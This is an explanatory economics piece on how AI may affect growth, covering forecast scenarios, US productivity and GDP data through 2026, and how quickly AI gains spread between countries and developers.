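In the median result, output in 2030 is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and growth in the final year is 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results runs from 3 to 10 percent growth. Respondents disagreed widely about how much time AI would save on work that suits it. About 30 percent expected it to save none, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

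When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the American public directly, their median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4 percent a year, well below 5 percent. The model's result averages about 3.4 percent a year since 2024, one percentage point higher than the public's forecast.

The conversion from the eight tasks to the whole economy may explain some of this. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues translate into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when they asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do the work that takes up 27 percent of their hours. Using 27 percent instead of 71 percent would cut the TFP gain by more than 60 percent.

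### Which inputs explain the spread

The TFP gain from the simple formula is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The affected share contributes a factor of 2.5, the usage share a factor of 3 and the gain per task a factor of about 2.7. The forecasts range so widely because forecasters who are pessimistic about one input tend to be pessimistic about all three, and the differences multiply.

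The same is true of the gap between Acemoglu and the substantial scenario, where the TFP gain is about five times as large as Acemoglu's. The affected share is 1.5 times as high, the usage share 1.7 times and the saving 1.9 times. The gain also arrives by 2030 instead of over ten years, which further widens the difference in yearly growth.

These inputs cannot explain the largest forecasts. If AI did all cognitive work and made each cognitive task 57 percent more productive, TFP would rise by about 17 percent, or 1.6 percentage points a year over a decade. Growth of 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model or 30 percent in GATE requires machines that can replace workers throughout the economy, so that output can be reinvested in more machines.

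Experts also disagree about how AI's abilities would affect growth. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* finds that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run outcomes remains when they assume the same AI progress. The dispute therefore depends more on the usage share, the gain per task and the feedback from research than on the affected share. The survey cannot separate the first three because its scenarios specify only what AI can do.

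## What growth and productivity figures show so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, and it varies widely from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts average growth over the previous three years at about 2.5 percent.

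Headlines about AI's contribution to this growth often mix three effects. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, and some of that spending counts as output. Workers who use AI may produce more per hour. Researchers who use AI may make discoveries sooner, which would raise productivity later. Data centres add to growth directly only while spending on them keeps rising, whereas most of the forecasts for 2030 and beyond depend on higher productivity and faster discovery.

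### Data centres and imported chips

Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, notes that this is already more than companies spent on telecoms and fibre in the late 1990s. But this spending has added little to American GDP because other countries make most of the equipment.

Statisticians calculate GDP as

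consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers and $90 million of that goes to foreign manufacturers. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $90 million, and GDP rises by $10 million. Imports are subtracted because GDP measures only what the country itself produces, not because they damage the economy.

Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened if data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above that trend came to 1.3 percent of GDP. Because three-quarters of it went on imports, GDP was only 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without it. Spread over the period since the boom began in mid-2024, that is an AI-baseline delta of little more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Rising share prices also made people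 spend more, and the two effects together raised GDP by 0.6 percent.

If data centre spending steadies at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, GDP would be 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028 and data centres would stop adding to growth. If the spending and the stock market gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Furman stresses that these estimates come from one model, which leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

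Imports also explain much of the disagreement over how much AI investment contributed to growth in 2025. Gizmodo reports an earlier calculation by Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. That figure does not subtract imports. Economists at the St. Louis Fed put the share at 39 percent in the third quarter, while the chief economist of Goldman Sachs said AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the year.

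Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, do subtract imports. They add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then deduct net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the results for two quarters, in percentage points at an annual rate:

| Quarter | Contribution before imports | Net imports | Contribution after imports |
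|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Early 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

Even the last column may be too high, because it includes software and power lines that have nothing to do with AI. Shares of growth are especially misleading in a weak quarter. In late 2025, for example, the contribution before subtracting imports was almost four times the economy's total growth.

The fast third quarter of 2026 follows the same pattern. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first official estimate. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports were about equal in the revised figures, so they roughly cancelled out.

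### Growth in output per hour

Productivity is better evidence of what AI does after companies buy it. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). The annual figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026).

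| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% a year |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% a year |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3% a year |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, up from a first estimate of 3.6 percent. That 1.3-point revision is three times the AI-baseline delta in the final year of Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario.

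Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reports in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (August 2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group, that productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasts for a decade, output per person will be 7 percent higher than at the old rate. The gain would be substantial but not unusual, since productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004.

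If AI caused all of the acceleration, and productivity would otherwise have kept growing at 1.5 percent a year, the AI-baseline delta would be 0.7 percentage points a year. But the 2010s were a slow decade by historical standards, and the current rate is almost exactly the average since 1947, so the acceleration could also be a return to normal growth for reasons other than AI.

More equipment per worker accounts for part of the growth in output per hour. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), labour productivity grew by 2.2 percent in 2025, of which capital contributed 0.9 points, workers' skills and experience 0.4 and TFP 0.8. TFP growth was down from 1.5 percent in 2024, although AI investment surged in 2025. Average TFP growth still rose from 0.6 percent a year in 2007–19 to 1.0 percent in 2019–25.

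The San Francisco Fed uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a period of high productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability is 57 percent based on labour productivity but only 21 percent based on TFP. Neither is strong evidence of a boom. But when the bank's economists ran the model with data only up to 1997, the result was also inconclusive, even though a boom had already begun.

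### How much people use AI at work

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, up from 18 percent in late 2025, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, put the share of workers using generative AI at 37 percent in August 2025, but the two surveys are not directly comparable.

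In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same as a year earlier. Profit is an imperfect guide to productivity, since competition may force a firm to pass its savings on to customers. A firm can also profit from AI by taking business from a rival, which adds nothing to total output.

All these surveys count users rather than the amount of work AI does. A firm that uses AI for one newsletter counts as much as a firm of the same size that uses it all day. Soto and colleagues cite surveys in which usage remains shallow even where many firms have adopted AI.

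### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration in productivity. Syverson points out that the acceleration began in 2022, when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. Americans had started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. But AI investment and use have since grown quickly, so AI could be sustaining an acceleration that something else began. Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

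Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for 1.4 percent of the economy's work, and that it made that work 35 to 57 percent more productive. Their formula gives a total TFP gain of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 percent. Since mid-2022, output per hour has risen about 2.8 percent more than it would have at the pace of the 2010s. Even if extra investment doubled AI's effect, AI would explain at most about a quarter of that difference. It would explain all of the difference only if people also used AI for roughly four times as much work as the model assumes. The 1.4 percent figure is a guess, but the surveys give little reason to think it is that far off.

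If AI caused the recent acceleration in productivity, the industries that use it most should have accelerated most. Syverson compares each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Sectors that use more AI did tend to improve more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because its contribution rose a lot but it uses little AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit.

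Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the sectors most exposed to AI, but those sectors were already ahead, and the gap hasn't clearly widened. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* tests six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, and finds that none predicts which industries accelerated up to 2024. CSIS attributes the acceleration to firms letting go of workers they had kept but didn't need, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Because the industry data end in 2024, these findings are better evidence about how the acceleration began than about what has sustained it since.

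### The productivity J-curve

AI could be raising productivity more than the figures show. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity growth is understated when a major new technology first spreads and overstated later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Firms have to retrain workers and reorganise before they benefit from the technology, and national accounts mostly don't count that effort as investment.

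Suppose 100 workers produce goods worth $10 million a year. Their firm adopts AI, and five of them spend a year redesigning how everyone works. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. Statisticians don't count the redesign as output, though they would have counted a new office if the five had built one instead. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new methods raise output to $10.6 million. Measured productivity jumps by almost 12 percent, although it is only 6 percent above where it started. Part of that 6 percent is a return on the redesign, but because nobody recorded the redesign as an investment, the return appears as productivity growth.

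Syverson writes that for other technologies, the understatement could have lasted well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10 percent. Current official figures put productivity growth at 2.3 percent in 2025, down from 3.2 percent in 2024. They don't support the view that the upturn has already arrived, which Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. On that view, the economy is entering the "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025.

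The J-curve is hard to test because it is consistent with both weak figures (during the investment phase) and strong ones (during the harvest). But to conceal one percentage point of growth in a year, unmeasured investment has to rise by about 1 percent of GDP, or some $340 billion, and it has to rise by the same amount again to conceal another point the next year. Unmeasured investment in reorganisation could plausibly conceal a few tenths of a point, but not the 13-point delta at the end of the extreme scenario.

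### What GDP leaves out

GDP also omits many benefits people get from AI. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical bill adds nothing to measured output, however useful the answer. If a firm replaces $1,000 of legal advice with equally good advice from a $10 AI system, spending falls by $990. Measured output falls too, unless statisticians recognise the AI advice as the same service at a lower price. Soto and colleagues note that this problem is common in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

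Faster discovery is even harder to see in these figures. National accounts generally value research by what it costs, so a laboratory that makes ten times as many discoveries on the same budget contributes no more to GDP that year. The gains appear only when firms use the discoveries. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger by 2030, so today's productivity figures contain almost no evidence about faster discovery. Some of the benefits may never count as output. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more to people than any effect on economic growth.

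### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Some economists have looked in existing data for early signs of much faster growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were becoming a good enough substitute for other inputs to cause a singularity, productivity and wages should accelerate, capital should grow ever faster relative to output, and owners of capital should receive a growing share of income.

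Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity were negative. The two positive signs were that capital's share of income was rising and that information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock. At the rates he observed, these trends would have taken on the order of a century to reach the levels associated with a singularity.

Those results predate the AI boom. The latest figures give a similar picture:

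| Expected sign | Recent US figures | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity accelerates | 2.3% a year since 2019, against 2.2% since 1947 | Barely |
| Capital's share of income rises | Labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 | Yes |
| Capital grows ever faster | 2.7% in 2025, similar to the previous four years | No |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Computer investment rising at an annual rate of 37% | Probably |
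| Wages accelerate | Hourly pay up 0.7% in a year, after inflation | No |

The fall in labour's share of income is the most striking positive result, but higher profits can cause it without any change in how easily machines replace people. The negative results are also inconclusive, because hyperbolic growth can look ordinary for decades. Tests based on observed acceleration may therefore give little warning.

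### Interest rates and investment

Market prices depend on what people expect, so they could in principle give earlier warning. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this idea to interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either expectation should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation) immediately. Real rates on long-term bonds were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

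The argument uses the same equation as Romer's model, r = ρ + ηg. With ρ at 2 percent and η at one, expected growth of 2 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 4 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent implies 12 percent.

This inference holds only if investors have thought seriously about AI, enough of them can act on their views, and they expect to share in the gains. The last condition may fail. Workers who feared getting almost none of the extra output would save more, which would push interest rates down.

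Low long-term interest rates are also weaker evidence against a boom that ends but leaves output much higher than against decades of explosive growth. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent above its no-AI path. If it stayed 32 percent above that path, average annual growth over 30 years would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points. With η at one and consumption rising in line with output, the real rate on a 30-year bond would rise by the same amount.

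A rise in interest rates wouldn't prove the opposite. In Furman's simulations, the data-centre boom increases demand in an economy already near full employment, which leads the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Brown reports that consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, which gives the Federal Reserve another reason to raise rates.

Investment seems to give more reason for optimism. The San Francisco Fed suggests that companies may be spending so much on AI because they expect a productivity boom. The size of the boom they expect depends on how much income they need from the investment. If data-centre spending stays at $840 billion a year and the equipment loses 25 percent of its value annually, the equipment in use would eventually be worth about $3.4 trillion. To cover that depreciation and give investors a 10 percent return, it would have to earn about $1.2 trillion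 a year, or 3.5 percent of current US GDP, on top of electricity and other running costs.

Investors therefore need to expect large revenues, but they need not expect explosive growth. The best policy in Epoch AI's GATE model was to invest $25 trillion worldwide in 2025, about 30 times current US spending on data centres. Inferring growth from investment also assumes that companies are investing for profit rather than from fear of falling behind, and that their forecasts are reasonable. Some of the revenue could come from foreign customers, or from business that other American firms lose.

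Share prices have the same limitation. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. This implies that investors expect high profits at a few firms, which need not mean much faster growth in total output.

### Which scenarios the data can rule out

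It is too early to rule out any of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 from the figures, because they hardly diverge before 2028. The figures also aren't enough to confirm that AI has had a measurable effect. Revisions raised estimated productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points in both 2024 and 2025, more than Acemoglu expects AI to add in a year.

Growth and productivity figures rule out a very large effect from AI so far. With output growing by about 2.5 percent a year, an AI-baseline delta of three points would mean the economy would have shrunk without AI. GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 also looks wrong, since growth would have to rise roughly ninefold within a year.

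Annual growth would be more informative than another strong quarter. A full year of growth above 5 percent that wasn't a rebound from a recession would be hard to reconcile with the modest scenario, in which growth reaches only 2.4 percent.

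## How ideas spread, and who keeps the gains from them

Ideas are nonrival, so a country doesn't use them up and its stock can keep growing. But everyone else who learns them can use them too, so an AI boom in one country could raise growth everywhere. Whether the leader keeps an advantage depends on how many ideas it produces, how well it can exclude others from them, and how fast they spread.

### Catching up with a leader

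Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*, proposed two simple models of how a follower learns. Their starting point was that better-educated farmers tend to adopt new methods sooner. In the first model, a follower uses each technology a fixed number of years after it appears, and education shortens the delay. In the second, a follower closes a constant fraction m of the remaining gap each year:

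dA_F/dt = m(A_L − A_F),

where A_L is the leader's technology and A_F the follower's. Education raises m. Dividing by A_F gives the follower's growth rate, m(A_L/A_F − 1), which is higher the further behind it is.

Suppose the leader grows at a constant rate g. If the follower grows more slowly than that, the gap widens, which speeds the follower up. If it grows faster, the gap narrows and it slows down. It settles where the two rates are equal:

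m(A_L/A_F − 1) = g, so A_L/A_F = 1 + g/m.

The follower eventually grows as fast as the leader but never reaches its level. With g at 2 percent and m at 0.19, the leader stays about 11 percent ahead. Doubling m cuts the lead to about 5 percent without changing either country's long-run growth, so faster learning has a level effect.

*Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991), by Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer, examines what two identical countries must exchange to benefit from each other's research. In one version, research needs only skilled labour and existing ideas, as in Romer's 1990 model. Trade in goods then doubles the market for every design, but it also makes skilled workers more valuable in production, so nobody moves into research and long-run growth stays the same. If the countries also share ideas, each researcher can draw on twice as many. In the earlier example,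 where integration raised growth from 1 to 3.1 percent a year, all of the gain therefore comes from the flow of ideas.

In the other version, research uses machines and other goods the same way production does, so trade in goods alone raises growth as much as full integration. This version may fit AI research better, because AI research needs huge numbers of chips. A country could then fall behind for lack of equipment even if its researchers could read every paper.

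In *International Technology Diffusion* (1999), Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum model countries that both invent and adopt ideas, using data on researchers, productivity and foreign patents for the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. They estimate that research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research done at home, and that the United States and Japan together drove roughly two-thirds of growth in each of the five countries. In the model, the countries that adopt ideas fastest are the most productive, but all countries eventually grow at the same rate, so producing most of the ideas gave the United States and Japan no permanent lead in growth. All five countries had strong universities and industries, so the estimates are of little use for judging how quickly ideas reach poorer countries.

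### What faster growth does to a fixed lag

The first of Nelson and Phelps's models gives a simple formula for the gap. If the leader's output per person grows at a continuously compounded rate g, and the follower is always where the leader was D years ago, the ratio of their incomes is

e^(gt) / e^(g(t − D)) = e^(g × D).

D is the diffusion lag, the time between the leader's use of a technology and the follower's productive use of it. The gap between them depends on the lag multiplied by the growth rate, so a delay that hardly matters at today's growth rates could matter a great deal in a boom.

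| Diffusion lag | 2% growth | 5% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 1 year | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 20 |

Suppose the leader's growth jumps from 2 to 30 percent and the follower is five years behind. For five years the leader-follower delta is 28 percentage points. Then the follower's growth jumps too, and the delta returns to zero, but the leader is now 4.5 times as rich as the follower, up from 1.1 times before the jump. If the leader's growth later falls back to 2 percent, the follower keeps growing at 30 percent for another five years and the ratio returns to 1.1, so a temporary boom with a fixed lag does not permanently widen the gap.

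However, the lag may not stay fixed. In Nelson and Phelps's second model, with m set to 0.19, the income ratio is also 1.1 at 2 percent growth but only 2.6 at 30 percent. The follower's effective lag shrinks from five years to about three because it has more to learn from a leader that is further ahead. In practice, faster growth should also shorten the lag by making adoption more profitable, but building power stations and training engineers take time however large the reward.

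Delays in getting new technology also can't explain most of today's inequality between countries. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. For delay alone to produce a ratio of 25 at 2 percent growth, Mali would have to lag Britain by 161 years, far longer than mobile phones or the internet took to arrive. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that arrival lags have shrunk over two centuries, while differences in how intensively countries use each technology have grown. They attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to these differences in intensity of use.

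### A model of delayed adoption in poorer countries

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, applies the fixed lag to AI. In its central scenario, the leading economies, including China, automate all their tasks over 15 years, and their growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. The 18 percent comes from Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy. Other low- and middle-income countries, home to 5.4 billion people, get the same boost ten years later.

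The central result compares these countries with themselves, with and without the delay. In Latham-Proença's technical note, the logarithm of the income ratio at any time equals the total boost that the path without a delay has received over the past D years. Once both paths are receiving the full boost of 16 percentage points, 25 years after the start, the ratio is

e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95.

Average income is therefore much higher than today, but about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion in extra income, after discounting future income by 4 percent a year.

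The lag comes from costs, since automation pays off later where labour is cheap. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year, and the worker it would replace earns $65,000 in Seattle but $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. Poorer countries also tend to have higher interest rates, less reliable electricity and fewer specialists. If the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is x times less favourable than in the leading economies, and machine costs halve every h years, then

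D = h × log₂(x).

With x at 10 and h at three years, the lag is about ten years. Using the thirtyfold wage gap as x would give 15, but Latham-Proença points out that wages overstate the difference in costs. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but also process fewer accounts, so the costs per account are much closer.

Historical adoption lags provide another check. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast adopters, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years because, on average, non-Western countries use technologies only 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. This adjustment is rough because a permanent shortfall in use is not the same as a delay.

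The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table varies one assumption at a time and gives the ratio after both paths have received the full boost.

| Assumption | Income without the lag, relative to income with it |
|---|---|
| Central scenario | 5.0 times |
| Lag of 5 years | 2.2 times |
| Lag of 20 years | 25 times |
| Only 75% of remaining human tasks automated | 2.7 times |
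| Only 50% of remaining human tasks automated | 1.8 times |
| Growth of 10% under full automation | 2.2 times |
| Growth of 30% under full automation | 16 times |
| AI adds only 1 point to growth | 1.1 times |

The last row is close to what economists expect even if AI progresses rapidly. Under their forecasts, a ten-year lag would cost poorer countries about a tenth of their potential income rather than four-fifths.

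In the model, the final ratio doesn't depend on how long the leading economies take to automate, but in reality it probably would, because falling machine costs both speed up automation in rich countries and shorten the lag. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the formula would give a lag of five years. Latham-Proença acknowledges that it is therefore hard to justify combining a very fast takeoff with a long lag.

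The model also assumes that the boost eventually arrives in full. Rasmus Andersen, whom Coefficient Giving quotes, objects that many countries never completed earlier transitions such as electrification. If poorer countries ended up automating only 75 percent of their remaining tasks, their growth would reach about 12 percent while the leading economies grew by 18 percent, a leader-follower delta of 6 points for as long as those rates lasted.

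Other omitted factors could narrow the gap. AI might replace scarce expertise, such as the chemical engineers a factory in Nigeria cannot find. Trade could also help, particularly for countries that export minerals. Coefficient Giving doubts that either would offset the barriers to adoption, but it concedes that its conclusion depends on robots being able to do physical work. If AI could automate only office work, poorer countries could specialise in physical production, and the delay would matter much less.

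Whether poorer countries later catch up depends on what drives growth. They can copy ideas for free, but they have to buy or build the machines that use them. In a machine economy with growth of s·q − d, countries that invested less would still grow more slowly even if ideas that raise q spread everywhere.

### Early evidence across countries

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers considered whether AI would cause a second "Great Divergence", the historians' term for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The report shows that investment in AI is highly concentrated. American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies, though China's government also spends heavily. The United States had about 74 percent of the AI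 computing power in one dataset, which covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

The ability to build good models is less concentrated. Seven countries have produced a model that ranks in the world's top 200, and the furthest behind of them, Israel, trails the United States by only 11 months. Use is more widespread still, except in the poorest countries. Middle-income economies accounted for half of generative AI use in 2024, but low-income ones for less than 1 percent.

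None of these figures measures a leader-follower delta. The Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates that AI could raise GDP by 1 to more than 45 percent. Most are for the United States or the world, and they use different methods, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless. The council also largely leaves AI that can do every human task out of its analysis. Its figures show a large American lead in the inputs to AI development, but provide much weaker evidence that this lead will produce faster growth.

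*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, Bank for International Settlements, 2025) does estimate a difference. It uses data on 16 industries in 56 economies to examine whether industries that can use AI more, such as finance, grew faster between 2022 and 2023 in countries better prepared to adopt it. Its measure of preparedness combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

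They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in preparedness raised growth by about two percentage points more in highly exposed industries than in barely exposed ones. They then applied the same increase to each country's mix of industries. Compared with Cambodia, the country with the smallest effect, growth rose on average by 0.6 points more in advanced economies and 0.4 points more in emerging economies. The leader-follower delta is therefore about 0.2 points, which would make advanced economies about 2 percent richer relative to emerging ones after ten years.

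That difference reflects only the mix of industries, because the calculation gives every country the same increase in preparedness. Advanced economies are also already better prepared, so the true delta could be larger. The bigger problem is that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it is hard to believe that businesses used AI enough in 2023 to change the growth of whole industries by two points. Well-prepared countries may have had faster-growing banks and software companies that year for other reasons. Gambacorta and colleagues controlled for industrial robots, but not for every such difference.

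Developing AI may also matter less than using it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* argues that the two are fairly independent, citing Microsoft data in which the United States ranks 24th by the share of people who use generative AI. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates rank near the top without being leading developers. Like the American surveys, this comparison measures how many people use AI, not how much work it does. Still, it is evidence that a country can adopt AI quickly without developing it, provided it has the electricity, internet access and skills.

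### How little innovators keep

Leading countries could also benefit by selling AI to everyone else. That depends on how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep, which economists call appropriability.

Firms can protect an idea with a patent, which requires publishing it, or with secrecy, which works only if rivals cannot figure out the idea from the product. Often neither is enough, and the profits go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales networks and customer relationships needed to turn an idea into a business. In the economist David Teece's classic example from 1986, the British company EMI invented the CT scanner, but competitors with stronger positions in medical equipment, such as General Electric, took over the market.

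NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports William Nordhaus's estimate that, between 1948 and 2001, American innovators at first captured about 7 percent of an innovation's value to society. That share then shrank by 20 percent a year as patents expired and rivals caught up, so it would be 2.3 percent after five years and 0.8 percent after ten. Over the life of an innovation, innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value, and nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

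The share varies widely around this average. Drug companies with strong patents keep much more than 2.2 percent, while better methods of weather forecasting are often public and earn their inventors nothing. Nordhaus suggested that investors in the late 1990s overestimated the share internet companies could keep. If those companies could keep 90 percent of the value they created, their total market value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise. At the historical rate, it should have risen by only about $400 billion.

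Low appropriability also limits what a leading country gains. Suppose one country accounts for a quarter of world output and produces every new idea, which all countries adopt immediately. Its firms keep 2.2 percent of the gains, and the rest is spread across the world in proportion to output. If the ideas are worth 10 percent of world output, the leader gains about 10.7 percent and everyone else about 9.8 percent. If its firms kept half of the gains, the leader would gain 25 percent and everyone else 5 percent. Large profits can therefore create a gap between countries even when technology spreads instantly.

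### How long AI developers stay ahead

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it possible to measure how quickly rivals catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched a level that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

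Other measures mostly give similar lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in computer security by comparing the best open-weight model with earlier proprietary ones.

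Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The true lead is therefore probably longer than three months, though none of this evidence suggests a lead of several years.

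The lag has also been fairly stable. Several major open-weight releases since mid-2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind the leading models when they came out, even though the leading models improved greatly over that period. This matches the standard result for countries, in which a follower improves as fast as the leader but stays behind it. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best proprietary models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks.

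A 93-day lag has a much larger effect on the cost of AI than on national income. If the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, a buyer 93 days behind pays about 1.9 times as much for it. A whole country 93 days behind would be less than 1 percent poorer if growth were 2 percent a year, and about 7 percent poorer if growth were 30 percent.

### Copying a model through its answers

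Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it, because its answers contain some of what it has learned. In distillation, developers train one model on the output of another. In 2023, researchers at Stanford built Alpaca for less than $600 by training an existing small model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that early models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style, which initially impressed human judges. But they closed little of the gap in ability with ChatGPT on tasks their training examples didn't cover.

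Distillation works much better for reasoning. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model. It solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved only 47 percent. DeepSeek had full access to R1, but a rival may see only a model's final answers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

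A follower that relies on distillation can shorten its lag but cannot overtake the leader, because the leader's model has to exist first. Followers that also do their own research could still pass the leader. The steady lag of a few months could result from either distillation or the followers' own research, so it doesn't show how well open-weight developers would do without models to copy.

### Whether a short lead pays

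A lead of a few months gives developers little time to recover their costs. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost about $490 million to train. If rivals matched such a model after four months and competition then drove its price down to its running costs, the developer would need to earn more than $120 million a month above those costs just to pay for training. With a year's lead, about $40 million a month would be enough.

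Sales at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were more than tripling each year in late 2024, but rapid sales growth is not evidence of high profits. According to The Information, OpenAI expected in September 2025 to spend $115 billion more than it took in by 2029. Losses are also hard to interpret, because a company might earn a large profit on each model and spend more than that on developing the next.

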